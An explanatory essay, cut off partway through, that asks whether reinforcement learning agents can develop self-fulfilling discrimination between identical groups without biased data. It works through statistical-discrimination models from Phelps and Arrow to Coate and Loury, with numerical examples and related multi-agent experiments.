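# Can reinforcement learning agents develop self-fulfilling group discrimination without biased data?

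## What would count as self-fulfilling discrimination without biased data?

Self-fulfilling discrimination is unequal treatment of two groups that creates the difference between them that then justifies it. It is a special case of statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker who cannot see a trait such as skill directly treats a person's group as evidence about it. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow laid the groundwork in the early 1970s, in work on how a labor market could treat people unequally even if no employer disliked anyone. A programmer can test whether the same thing happens among artificial agents that learn by trial and error, by giving them no record of past inequality and seeing whether they come to treat two initially identical groups differently and so make the groups different.

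A simulated labor market might contain a few hundred worker programs and a few dozen employer programs. A coin toss makes each worker blue or green, and the color doesn't affect what the worker can do. In every round, a worker first decides whether to pay for training, which makes it qualified. An employer then sees the worker's color and a test result, which may be a clear pass, a clear fail or something in between, and accepts or rejects the worker. An accepted worker earns a wage. The employer gains if that worker is qualified and loses if not. Workers and employers all start with random behavior and adjust it to the rewards they get.

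Now suppose that in the early rounds, by chance, somewhat fewer blue workers than green ones train. Employers lower their estimate of blue workers and begin to accept only those with clear passes, while still accepting green workers with unclear results. Training is now less likely to lead to a job for a blue worker, because employers reject even a qualified one if its test result is unclear. If this makes training sufficiently less worthwhile, fewer blue workers train. The employers' low estimate, which began by chance, is then correct, and any employer that checks it against the hiring records will find that it fits.

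In theory, self-fulfilling discrimination can arise without biased data. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model by the economists Coate and Loury in which workers in both groups face the same training costs. Under some assumptions about how those costs are distributed, there are at least two stable outcomes, one with more training than the other, and each group can settle into a different one. The result depends on the decision-maker seeing the group label but only imperfect evidence of quality, on workers choosing their quality at a cost before anyone judges them, and on that choice responding to the treatment they expect. The model doesn't establish whether agents that learn from reward would reach the unequal outcome, and the published experiments mostly test something else.

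### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns which actions to take from the numerical rewards that follow them, without being told the right answers. The agent's policy is the rule that links each situation it observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. In the standard account, given in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. For an employer in the simulated market, the situation is a worker's color and test result, the actions are accept and reject, and the reward might be +1 for accepting a qualified worker and −1 for accepting an unqualified one.

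Many agents keep a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation. In a one-step decision like hiring, the update is simple:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate η is a small number that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. An employer with η = 0.1 might value "accept a blue worker with an unclear test" at 0.5. If it accepts such a worker, who turns out to be unqualified, and receives a reward of −1, its estimate drops to 0.35. (In longer tasks, the update also counts the value of the situation the action leads to.) For this kind of agent, a "belief" about blue workers is only a number like this. Other methods adjust the policy directly and store no estimate, so the belief exists only in how the agent acts.

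An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate follows a greedy policy. The estimate may be wrong, and an agent that never tries the alternative cannot find out. Exploration means trying an option that currently looks worse in order to learn about it. A common method is to act greedily most of the time and at random otherwise. In Murphy's example, an agent choosing between two actions acts at random a tenth of the time, so it takes the better-looking action with probability 0.95, whether the two estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Boltzmann exploration instead ties the probabilities to the size of the gap and splits the near-tie 55 to 45. Under the first method, an employer choosing between a blue and a green candidate can turn a trivial gap in its estimates into very lopsided hiring.

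Each action a reinforcement learner takes affects what it observes afterwards, whereas a program that learns to sort photographs from a fixed file gets the same photographs whatever it guesses. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this effect among the features that set reinforcement learning apart. For example, an employer that rejects a blue worker learns nothing about how that worker would have done. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes more generally that the agent has to learn about its environment from data that arrive while its own decisions are influencing that environment.

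An agent's choices affect some environments more than others. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, the agent pulls levers with unknown payouts. Each pull gives it new information but doesn't change the machines. Hiring would be a bandit problem if workers' qualifications were fixed, but in the simulated market they aren't, because the workers are learning too.

With several learners at once, each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but it stops being the best reply once the opponent adjusts, even though the game itself hasn't changed. Each agent's best behavior therefore changes as the others learn, and the agent struggles to tell whether a change in its reward came from its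 own behavior or someone else's. For example, if the share of qualified blue workers falls, an employer's records look the same whether blue workers are less able or have stopped training because employers became strict with them.

### What "without biased data" requires

The phrase needs pinning down, because inequality can get into an experiment by several doors.

Workers of both colors must have the same spread of abilities and training costs, and the test should be equally accurate for both. Onuchic works through Phelps's version of the problem and shows that a noisier test for one group is enough to make an employer treat two people with the same result differently, even if the groups are equally productive.

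No one's reward may depend on color. The only thing about the worker that affects the employer's payoff is whether the worker is qualified. This rules out taste-based discrimination, which means treating a group worse out of dislike, even to one's own detriment. The economist Gary Becker modeled it in 1957 as a loss of satisfaction employers feel when they hire Black workers.

Finally, color and quality must be unrelated at the start, both in any records of past hiring decisions and in the starting population. An agent with no such records will still learn a link from experience if its partners' color is correlated with their behavior. A language model raises a similar difficulty because it was trained on a great deal of human writing before the experiment began.

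Even under these conditions, the agents generate their own data, which can become unequal. If 100 blue and 100 green workers each train with probability one half, the two groups' training rates will differ by seven percentage points or more in roughly a third of samples through chance alone. "Without biased data" therefore means that any inequality in the record comes from luck and the agents' own choices. The question is then whether further learning erases an accidental gap or reinforces it.

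If nothing in a simulation's design favors a color, blue should come off worse in about half of the unequal runs and green in the other half. If the same color loses every time, that suggests the designer overlooked an asymmetry. An average over many runs could show perfect equality even if every run ended in discrimination, so researchers have to measure the gap within each run before averaging. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025), an experiment with language-model agents, reports a similar pattern, with stereotypes in a single run but nearly uniform links between agents and jobs across all runs combined.

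### Four sources of unequal treatment

An employer might reject more blue workers than green ones for any of several different reasons, and a chart of its decisions would look much the same in each case.

One possibility is an inherited correlation, a link between label and quality that already existed in the training data or the training population. An employer trained where few blue workers were qualified keeps its estimates, which were accurate there, when it moves to a place where the colors do not differ. In a boat-race game designed for *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021), agents trained with partners whose color correlated with their behavior kept choosing partners by color in new groups where it did not.

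A sampling trap can arise without such a history. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models short-lived firms that hire one after another and learn from past hires. If several hires from one group happen to perform poorly, firms may underestimate that group and stop hiring from it, even though the groups are the same. They then never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Each firm is still acting sensibly in its own interest, because a trial hire would cost it something now and mainly benefit later firms. A long-lived employer would have more reason to make trial hires, since it could use what it learned.

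Inequality can also be a convention about who gets more. Suppose a blue and a green agent must divide ten coins, and each receives what it demands only if the two demands add up to ten or less. If green agents always demand six and blue agents four, everyone's expectations are correct, even though neither group is better at anything. A blue agent that demands five gets nothing, and a green agent that demands five gets five coins instead of six. Tang, Gelpí and Cunningham (2023), in *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite several bargaining models in which unequal conventions form between social categories although every agent only maximizes its own benefit.

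The opening example is none of these. Its low estimate of blue workers is what Coate and Loury call self-confirming, meaning that acting on the estimate makes it true. The groups end up differing in who has trained, but not in ability or training costs. An employer that became lenient on its own would mostly take on unqualified workers. A typical blue worker that trained on its own would bear the full training cost and still face strict employers. If employers and blue workers changed together, they could reach the better outcome, and Onuchic notes that in the Coate-Loury model the group inequality would then disappear without making the other group worse off.

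| Source of unequal treatment | Do the groups really differ in the end? | Is the decision-maker's belief true? | Does a single agent gain by changing course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited correlation | In the old population, yes; in the new one, not necessarily | True of the old population; false of the new one if the link is gone | Yes, once the link is gone: the decision-maker does better by judging individuals |
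| Sampling trap | No | No | Yes, if it lasts long enough to use what it learns; a short-lived one does not |
| Convention about shares | Only in what they demand and receive | Yes | No |
| Self-fulfilling belief | Yes, in who has invested; no, in ability or cost | Yes | No, as long as it is one of many |

A common check on a learning system is to compare its predictions with what happened. This would expose a sampling trap if someone collected the missing data, but it can't detect a self-fulfilling belief (the third column), because the belief makes the predictions come true. To detect one, a researcher has to ask how the workers would have behaved under a different standard, which the hiring records don't show.

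Real cases can also mix the rows. The closest experiment with reinforcement learners is in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The traders learn at the same time as a market that predicts their behavior, and the market's expectations change what the traders do. But the groups start out with a real difference. In the groups that matter for the result, specialists in one skill outnumber specialists in the other by two to one. When Gelpí and colleagues replaced the traders with new ones whose skills were unrelated to their group, the stereotyped behavior persisted and grew stronger. This is good evidence that expectations can sustain a difference after its original cause has gone. The experiment doesn't show whether expectations could create a difference from nothing, and because each trader's skill is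 fixed, no trader chooses whether to become qualified.

Related work has the same gap. In the boat-race study, the correlation is already present in the training population, and the partners have stopped learning, so they cannot respond to how the agent treats them. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, use arbitrary labels, but they write a group bias into some of the agents by hand and study how the population then behaves.

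## Why would a rational decision-maker judge individuals by their group?

The employers in the simulated market have nothing against blue workers, yet they treat color as evidence. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) explains why an employer who cares only about profit might do this. It compares the employer to a traveler choosing where to eat in a strange town, who believes the hotel restaurant is usually worse than the others and so always eats elsewhere. The traveler will sometimes miss a better dinner, but this rule is still the best one available if finding out about each restaurant takes enough time and trouble.

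An employer who can't cheaply find out how good an applicant is may likewise use skin color or sex as a stand-in. "Rational" here means only that the rule maximizes expected profit given what the employer knows. Phelps wrote that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," and did not offer his explanation as an excuse.

### Reading a noisy test score

Suppose an employer wants to know a worker's ability but sees only a test score, which equals ability plus a random error. Ability varies around the group's average in a bell curve, and the errors average out to zero. A very high score usually reflects both high ability and good luck, so the employer should expect the worker's true ability to lie somewhat closer to the average than the score does. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the best estimate as a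 weighted average (they use a Greek letter for g):

estimate = (1 − g) × group mean + g × score

g = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of error)

Variance measures spread and is the square of the standard deviation. The weight g is the test's reliability and runs from 0 to 1. With a perfect test, g is 1 and the group mean doesn't affect the employer's estimate. As the test gets noisier, g falls towards 0 and the employer's estimates for everyone in a group move closer to the group's mean.

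The groups may have different means. Suppose green workers average 100 and blue workers 90, with g = 0.5 for both. A green worker who scores 120 gets an estimate of 110, and a blue worker with the same score gets 105. The gap between the estimates for equal scorers is (1 − g) times the gap between the means, so a better test with g = 0.8 would shrink it from 5 points to 2. Aigner and Cain point out that, at every level of ability, workers from the lower-scoring group can also expect less pay than workers from the other group, even though each group's average pay matches its average productivity.

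Now suppose both groups have an average ability of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, but the test is noisier for blue workers. If the test error has a standard deviation of 5 for green workers and 10 for blue workers, g is 0.8 for green and 0.5 for blue. The employer then estimates that a worker who scores 120 has an ability of 116 if green and 110 if blue. For a score of 80, the estimates are 84 and 90. A blue worker's score therefore changes the employer's estimate less, whether the score is high or low.

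Phelps discussed the noisier test only briefly, at the end of his article. His main version of the second case assumed that ability varied more widely among Black applicants. This raises g for them, so an employer would rank a Black applicant with a high enough score above a white applicant with the same score. Aigner and Cain found this unappealing and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in US college admissions, predicted Black students' grades less reliably than white students'. The noisier test has since become the standard version, and *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) presents it as Phelps's second case.

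Scores average 100 in both groups, so the estimates do too, and if employers pay each worker the estimate, both groups earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain therefore denied that Phelps's model showed economic discrimination. Onuchic separates two meanings of discrimination that are conflated in this dispute. At the individual level, it means that two people with the same score are treated differently, as they are here, while at the group level it means that two groups with the same abilities get different average pay, which requires further assumptions.

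A hiring threshold can lead an employer to hire the two groups at different rates. If the employer accepts only workers whose estimate is at least 110, a green worker needs a score of 112.5 and a blue worker needs 120, so about 13% of green workers and 8% of blue workers get in. Aigner and Cain give an extreme example in which the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other. An employer who hires only workers it expects to be above average takes half of the first group and nobody from the second. Which group is favored depends on the threshold. If the employer in the first example rejected only workers with estimates below 90, it would accept 92% of blue workers and 87% of green workers.

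Risk aversion can also make the groups' average wages differ. After the employer sees the score, the remaining variance in ability is 20 for a green worker and 50 for a blue one, so a risk-averse employer will pay the blue worker less. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain large wage gaps, because big firms can spread the risk over many hires and less risk-averse employers would bid up the underpaid group's wages. An agent that maximizes its expected reward, as in standard reinforcement learning, is not risk-averse unless its designer makes it so.

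### How a belief can produce the difference

Phelps's model can't produce discrimination between groups that start out identical. If blue and green workers have the same mean and spread of ability and take an equally accurate test, the formula gives the same estimate for the same score, regardless of color. The groups must already differ in ability or in how accurately the test measures it, so the model fails the "no biased data" condition.

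Phelps suggested that the employer's low opinion of a group might come from past experience with its members or from prevailing beliefs about how prejudice had held them back. He added in parentheses that discrimination resting on such prejudice perpetuates itself. But his model treats the group mean as fixed, so the employer's actions cannot change it.

Economists often cite Phelps and Kenneth Arrow together, but Fang and Moro stress that the two proposed different sources of inequality. In Arrow's 1973 model, workers partly choose how skilled they are, so an employer's belief about their skill can affect how skilled they become.

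A later model by Lundberg and Startz, which Fang and Moro also describe, keeps Phelps's noisy test but lets workers raise their own productivity by investing in skills. An extra point of productivity raises a worker's expected score by a point, but the employer credits the worker with only a fraction g of it. Each worker therefore invests in proportion to g, and with the reliabilities above, blue workers invest five-eighths as much as green ones. Blue workers end up less productive and earn less on average, but the cause is still a test that was less reliable for them from the start.

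Arrow did without even that. In Fang and Moro's account, his firms have skilled and unskilled jobs. Anyone can do the unskilled job, but only workers who have paid to train can do the skilled one. The cost of training differs from worker to worker, with the same distribution in both groups. A firm sees a worker's group for free but has to pay to find out whether the worker is skilled. It pays a skilled wage to those who are and nothing to those who aren't. Competition drives profits to zero, so the cost of testing a worker equals the expected gain from doing so:

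cost of test = share skilled × (value of a skilled worker − skilled wage)

This can be rearranged to give the wage:

skilled wage = value of a skilled worker − cost of test / share skilled

Suppose a skilled worker is worth 100 to the firm and a test costs 10. If 80% of green workers have trained, the firm needs 1.25 tests on average to find a skilled one, which costs 12.5 and leaves 87.5 for the wage. If only 40% of blue workers have trained, the firm needs 2.5 tests on average and pays 75. With an unskilled wage of 50, training raises a green worker's wage by 37.5 and a blue worker's by 25.

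Suppose that in each group 40% of workers can train for less than 25 and 80% can train for less than 37.5. Then 40% of blue workers and 80% of green workers will train, as the firms expected, even though the workers' costs and the test are the same for both colors. The firms' expectations would also be correct if the colors were swapped, or if they expected 80% of both groups to train.

The model has a weakness. Fang and Moro observe that an untrained worker, who gets nothing in the skilled job and 50 in the unskilled one, should never agree to take the skilled job. If only trained workers applied, the firm would have no reason to test anyone. Coate and Loury's model avoids this problem by fixing wages in advance and letting firms see only an imperfect signal of skill.

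Arrow's argument also doesn't explain how one group came to be at 40% and the other at 80%. Fang and Moro note that most theories of this kind explain why inequality persists but treat its origin as a matter of history. In a simulation without a history, the first difference between the groups would have to arise by chance.

### When employers choose where to look

Phelps assumed that employers know less about one group. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, Echenique and Li (2022) ask whether employers might choose to know less about one of two identical groups. In their model, an employer has one promotion to give, to either Michael or Wendy. Each decides whether to work hard, and hard work raises the chance of being productive. The employer can study the two as closely as it likes, but removing more uncertainty takes more effort.

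In their numerical example, Michael works hard and is productive with probability 0.8, while Wendy does not work hard and is productive with probability 0.6. They are equally productive 56% of the time, Michael is better 32% of the time, and Wendy is better 12% of the time. Given the effort it takes to assess them, the employer does best to promote Michael in 98% of the cases where he is better, 74% of the ties and 9% of the cases where Wendy is better. It makes little effort to distinguish ties from cases where Michael is better, and mainly looks for the rare cases where Wendy is. The promoted worker is productive 90% of the time, compared with 92% if assessing them took no effort, so the employer loses very little by being less attentive.

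Wendy has less reason to work hard than Michael does. If she worked hard, she would usually turn a loss into a tie, and most ties go to Michael. If Michael slacked, he would usually turn a tie into a loss, and in those cases his chance of promotion would fall from 74% to 9%. Echenique and Li calculate that hard work would raise Wendy's overall chance of promotion by 8.1 percentage points, whereas slacking would lower Michael's by 9.8. (Their formula and rounded figures give about 6.5 for Wendy, which makes the contrast larger.) If each of them will work hard only when it makes a difference of at least 9 points, Michael will work and Wendy won't, so the employer was right to watch them differently.

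This meets the "no biased data" condition, since Michael and Wendy start out the same and the unequal information arises within the model. But discrimination is possible only when attention is moderately difficult for the employer. If attention is very easy, the employer compares the two properly and both work hard, while if it is very difficult, neither does. Making attention easier can therefore cause discrimination as well as end it. Echenique and Li suggest that this may help explain the mixed results of training programs that tell managers to slow down and deliberate.

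The employer may also prefer the unequal outcome. If assessing workers takes so much effort that equal treatment would leave both slacking, the employer earns more by motivating one of them and largely ignoring the other. This differs from the Coate-Loury model, in which employers too would be better off if both groups trained. The result requires that the workers compete for a single promotion, that working hard be a fairly small burden for them, and that the probabilities of being productive with and without hard work add up to more than one. The simulated market from the opening example judges each worker separately and provides the test result without any effort by the employer, so a programmer would have to change both features to look for this effect.

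### How a reward learner comes to use a label

None of these employers needs a concept of a group. Aigner and Cain point out that Phelps's formula is an ordinary regression line, which employers could in principle fit using the performance of the workers they hired. With enough examples, a program that adjusts its predictions to reduce its average squared error would approach the same line without being given group means or the reliability of tests. The weight it put on color would depend on how much color improved its predictions beyond what the test scores allowed, and would be zero if the test were perfect.

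The learning employer described earlier, which keeps a running estimate for each combination of color and test result, comes to judge workers by color even more simply. Suppose that 80% of green workers and 40% of blue workers have trained, as in the Arrow example, and that an unclear result is equally likely for trained and untrained workers. With the same rewards of +1 and −1, accepting workers with unclear results earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if they are green and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 if they are blue. If rejecting a worker earns nothing, the employer will learn to accept the green workers with unclear results and reject the blue ones.

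"Blue" is only part of the address where the program stores a number. The program would treat shoe size or the day of the week the same way if either predicted reward. In a neural network, color is one more input, and training increases its influence if that raises reward. The agents in the boat-race study had this kind of reason to use color, because they trained among partners whose color predicted their behavior. If 60% of each group had trained, accepting an unclear result would earn 0.2 for either color, and with enough experience the program's two estimates would end up close.

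That last step assumes that the employer keeps hiring from both groups. Aigner and Cain argued that mistaken beliefs about group averages would not last, because competition would drive the employers who held them out of business. A simulated employer that never goes bankrupt faces no such pressure and can stay in a sampling trap.

Ordinary reward learning is therefore enough to produce the employers' side of Arrow's argument once the groups train at different rates. The workers' side is harder to learn, because a blue worker has to find out from its own wages and training costs that training pays less for blue workers, while the employers are still learning too.

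## How can two identical groups end up unequal?

Arrow let employers pay the two groups differently. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) instead fixes one wage for each job, so employers can discriminate only in choosing whom to assign to it. Coate and Loury preferred this version because unequal pay for the same work openly breaks the law and is fairly easy to detect, whereas bias in job assignment is harder to spot.

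### Who moves when

Their employers give each worker either an ordinary job that anyone can do or a demanding, better-paid one that only a trained worker can do well. In the simulated market, accepting a worker corresponds to giving it the demanding job, and rejecting it corresponds to giving it the ordinary one. In both models, training comes first, then the test, then the employer's decision.

Each worker has a training cost c, which it knows before it decides whether to train. G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is at most c, and it is the same for both colors. Workers meet employers at random, and the test result is a number between 0 and 1. An accepted worker receives w, whether qualified or not, and if the worker is rejected, both sides receive zero.

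Training can be any preparation that takes effort or money. Coate and Loury mention working hard at school and developing good work habits. Workers want the job whether or not they can do it, so an employer learns nothing from their interest in it.

### The employer's standard

Qualified workers tend to get higher test results. Write fq for the likelihood of a given result if the worker is qualified and fu for its likelihood if the worker is not. If the employer believes that a share p of the group has trained, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular worker is qualified:

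chance qualified = p × fq / [p × fq + (1 − p) × fu]

The employer accepts the worker if this chance times the gain from a good hire is at least as large as the remaining chance times the loss from a bad one. A higher test result never lowers the chance, so the best policy is to accept members of the group whose results reach a cut-off, which Coate and Loury call the standard, s*(p).

The standard falls as p rises, because an employer that thinks well of a group needs less evidence about each member. This is Phelps's reasoning in another form, except that p now depends on what the workers do.

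### The worker's gain from training

An unqualified worker is sometimes accepted by mistake, so training is worth only the improvement it brings in the worker's chances. Let Fq(s) be the probability that a qualified worker scores below the standard s, and Fu(s) the same probability for an unqualified worker. The gain is then:

gain from training = w × [Fu(s) − Fq(s)]

The gain from training is zero if the standard is so low that everyone gets in or so high that nobody does. Between those extremes, it rises to a single peak and then falls. A worker trains if the cost of training is no higher than the gain, so the share of the group that trains is G(gain).

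An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody has a reason to change, given what everyone else does. Here it requires that the share the employers believe in be the share that their own standard produces:

p = G(w × [Fu(s*(p)) − Fq(s*(p))])

This equation applies to each color separately, so if it has only one solution, blue and green workers must train at the same rate. If it has more than one, employers can hold different beliefs about blue and green workers and be right about both.

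Several solutions are possible because the feedback in the opening example also runs in the other direction. When p is low, a more favorable belief leads employers to lower the standard, which encourages the training that supports the belief. Coate and Loury prove that two solutions with some training exist if, at some standard, the share of workers who would train is larger than the share employers must believe are trained to set that standard. This always holds if the wage, or the gain from a good hire relative to the loss from a bad one, is large enough. The proof assumes that no worker can train for free and that no test result is conclusive. Under those assumptions, there is also a solution in which nobody trains and employers accept nobody.

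Fang and Moro stress that there is not always more than one solution, because the number depends on how accurate the test is and how training costs vary among workers. Some solutions are also unstable. If employers slightly overestimate a group and the workers' response is larger than the error, beliefs move further from the solution. Coate and Loury therefore look for stable solutions, to which beliefs return after small errors.

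### A worked example

Coate and Loury also give a simplified case in which the test has only three outcomes. If a qualified worker's result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and an unqualified worker's anywhere from 0 to 5/6, then a result above 5/6 is a clear pass, since only a qualified worker can get it, and one below 0.5 is a clear fail. Results in between are unclear. A qualified worker gets an unclear result with probability 2/3 and otherwise passes, while an unqualified worker gets one with probability 0.4 and otherwise fails.

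Let training costs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the wage be 1. A good hire earns the employer 0.8 and a bad one costs it 1. The employer accepts clear passes and rejects clear fails, so it only has to decide what to do with unclear results. A lenient employer accepts them and a strict one does not. Accepting them pays if

p × 2/3 × 0.8 ≥ (1 − p) × 0.4 × 1

which works out as p ≥ 3/7, or about 43%.

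Under a lenient standard, a qualified worker always gets in and an unqualified one gets in 40% of the time. Training is therefore worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to a worker, so the 60% of workers whose training cost is below 0.6 will train. That is above 43%, so the employer is right to be lenient. Under a strict standard, a qualified worker gets in only with a clear pass, which happens a third of the time, and an unqualified worker never gets in. Training is then worth only 1/3, so 33% of workers train. That is below 43%, so the employer is right to be strict.

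| | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that trains | 60% | 33% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is qualified | 71% | 45% |
| Employer's average profit from accepting an unclear result | 0.29 | −0.18 |
| Share of the group that employers accept | 76% | 11% |
| Employer's average profit per worker it meets | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Worker's average payoff after training costs | 0.58 | 0.06 |

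Now suppose employers are lenient with green workers and strict with blue ones. Green workers are nearly twice as likely to train, but almost seven times as likely to get the job. A qualified green worker is certain to be hired, while an equally qualified blue worker has a one in three chance. A blue worker with a training cost of 0.5 would train if it were green. Because it is blue, training would bring it 0.33 on average, which is less than the cost, so it does better not to train.

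Small errors in an employer's beliefs don't change this outcome. An employer that believes 40% of blue workers have trained, when the true figure is 33%, will still be strict with them. As in Arrow's model, the colors could equally well be swapped, or both groups could end up the same.

In the lenient outcome, blue workers would earn more on average, and employers would make more than three times as much from each blue worker they met. Green workers would lose nothing, as Onuchic noted. Economists call two outcomes like these Pareto-ranked because one leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

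### Why the bad outcome lasts

An employer that understood all this might still be unable to change it. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so they respond to the average standard in the market. If one of fifty equally large employers became lenient with blue workers, and all blue workers knew it, their gain from training would rise from 0.333 to 0.339. The share of blue workers who train would rise by half a percentage point, while the lenient employer's profit per blue worker would drop from 0.09 to almost nothing.

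Change is possible if enough employers act together. In the worked example, if employers who together meet 36% of blue workers became lenient, the trained share would reach 3/7, and leniency would then be profitable for every employer. A single employer with at least about 28% of the market would earn more by committing to leniency than by staying strict, provided that the workers knew of the commitment and believed it.

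Coate and Loury consider the extreme case of a firm promoting its own staff, whose early efforts depend only on that firm. An employer that understood the situation would try different promotion standards to see whether its belief held up. But one that attributed the difference between the groups to innate ability might never think to, and its records would keep confirming its view. Coate and Loury regard this mistake as typical of real stereotypes, although when there are many employers, the bad outcome doesn't depend on anyone making it.

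### Could contracts, wages or competition remove it?

Employers in the model can only accept or reject workers. Ryoo (1995), in *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, objects that a better contract would eliminate the discriminatory outcome. A worker could post a bond, a sum of money that the firm keeps if the worker turns out to be unqualified.

The objection works in the example. If the bond is worth more than a third of the wage, a bad hire costs the employer less than 2/3. Accepting unclear results from blue workers is then profitable even while only a third of them are trained, so the strict standard is no longer the employer's best choice. If the bond equals the whole wage, an unqualified worker gains nothing from being hired, so training is worth the full wage of 1 and everyone trains.

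Such a bond requires that someone can later establish whether the worker was qualified, that workers have the money, and that they trust the employer not to make false claims. Ryoo responds by changing the model so that workers are unsure of their own ability and employers underestimate the ability of one group, so a better contract would not help. But this version starts from a false belief about the group, which the "no biased data" condition excludes.

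A related objection is that wages are fixed. An employer in the example earns 0.32 from each green worker it meets and 0.09 from each blue one, so it would like to attract green workers with higher pay or avoid blue workers altogether. Coate and Loury assume that equal-pay and fair-hiring laws prevent both. According to Fang and Moro, the main results would still hold if wages could adjust, as long as one worker's output doesn't depend on how many others do the same job.

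Competition between employers may not eliminate the bad outcome. Aigner and Cain expected competition to drive out employers with mistaken beliefs about a group, but the employers here are not mistaken. While blue workers train at the low rate, a lenient employer loses money. Coate and Loury concede that the result might change if employers began with different beliefs and workers had some choice of employer. In the example, if a lenient employer could publish its standard in advance and attract blue workers who trained with that standard in mind, it would find 60% of them qualified and earn 0.32 from each. The bad outcome therefore depends on workers being unable to choose a lenient employer before they train.

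### When one group's choices affect the other

Fang and Moro observe that the two groups in Coate and Loury's model do not affect each other. The groups can end up unequal only if the model has more than one equilibrium, and the better-off group gains nothing from the other's disadvantage. In other models the groups do affect each other, and inequality is possible even if a population without group distinctions would have only one equilibrium.

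Fang and Moro describe a model by the economists Andrea Moro and Peter Norman in which firms need both complex and simple work and compete for workers by paying them what they are expected to produce. If more green workers train, firms have more people for the complex job, so adding another person there is worth less and adding one to the simple job is worth more. Firms therefore move some blue workers into the simple job, where pay doesn't depend on the test, so blue workers have less reason to train.

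Each group's training thus discourages the other's, and the groups can end up specializing. Suppose that training costs nothing for a few workers in each group, who always train. If no other blue workers train, firms may put all blue workers in the simple job, because even one with the best possible test result is probably unqualified. Firms still need workers in the complex job, so they have to fill it with green workers, who then have a reason to train. Blue workers can't simply match the green rate of training, because trained workers would then be too plentiful for training to pay as well as before. Flexible wages therefore don't rule out discrimination, and they can make the favored group benefit from it.

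#### Search for jobs

Groups can end up unequal without differing in skill. In *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (Gu and Norman, 2020), the same fixed share of each group is qualified. High-tech firms want only qualified workers but see only an imperfect test result, while low-tech firms hire anyone but pay less. Only qualified workers have a real choice, between accepting a low-tech job and holding out for a high-tech one.

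Qualified workers' decision to accept or refuse low-tech jobs changes who is left looking for work. Suppose that 50 of 100 unemployed blue workers are qualified, and low-tech firms offer jobs to 40 of the 100 at random, 20 of them qualified. If everyone accepts, 60 workers remain unemployed and half are qualified. If the qualified workers refuse, 80 remain and 62.5% are qualified. High-tech firms can then use a lower standard for the group, so waiting for a high-tech job is more likely to succeed. In a group whose qualified members accept low-tech jobs, the standard stays high and accepting is sensible.

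Gu and Norman find that unequal outcomes can exist even if only one outcome treats the groups equally. The equal outcome can also be unstable. In the case they describe, qualified workers of both groups are indifferent between accepting a low-tech job and waiting. If the share of qualified workers is slightly higher in one group, either that group's qualified workers will all wait or the other group's will all accept the low-tech job, so a tiny accidental difference becomes a large one. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, an accident must be big enough to carry a group past the tipping point, which is 3/7 in the worked example.

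#### Ratings

In *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, Che, Kim and Zhong (2019) study online platforms where buyers choose sellers by their ratings. Sellers switch between high and low quality at random, equally often in both groups, and make no effort to improve. Each seller has a good or a bad rating. After a sale, the platform corrects a wrong rating with a certain probability, using the same rule for everyone.

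A good rating is more reliable if the seller trades often, because a seller whose quality has dropped is soon found out. Che and colleagues derive the chance that a seller with a good rating really is of high quality:

chance of high quality = 1 − d / (2d + m × a)

Suppose a seller's quality switches at a rate of 0.1 per period and each sale has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. A good rating is then 86% likely to be accurate for a seller who trades once per period, and 67% likely for one who trades a fifth as often. If buyers favor well-rated green sellers, those sellers trade more often and their good ratings become more trustworthy, which justifies the preference.

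More trade also makes a bad rating more reliable, but that discourages buyers, so any extra attention they give one group's badly rated sellers fades. The groups differ only in how much a good rating helps them.

This resembles a sampling trap, since buyers learn less about the group they neglect. But buyers are right that a blue seller's good rating is weaker evidence, even though blue sellers as a group are just as good. Unequal treatment arises if buyers find sellers easily and the platform corrects ratings at a moderate speed. Improving a platform can therefore create discrimination that was not possible before, and applying the same rating rule to both groups does not prevent it.

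### Evidence from people

*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) turns the Coate-Loury model into a classroom game. Students play employers, purple workers or green workers. Each worker draws a cost and decides whether to invest. The employer sees the worker's color and a test result, which is more likely to be good if the worker invested, and decides whether to hire.

In an experiment reported by Anderson, Fryer and Holt (2005) in *Discrimination*, green workers drew costs between $0 and $0.50 for the first ten rounds, while purple workers drew costs between $0.50 and $1. The players knew only that costs were random amounts up to $1. After the tenth round, both colors drew from the full range. In every session, green workers invested more and got more jobs during the first ten rounds.

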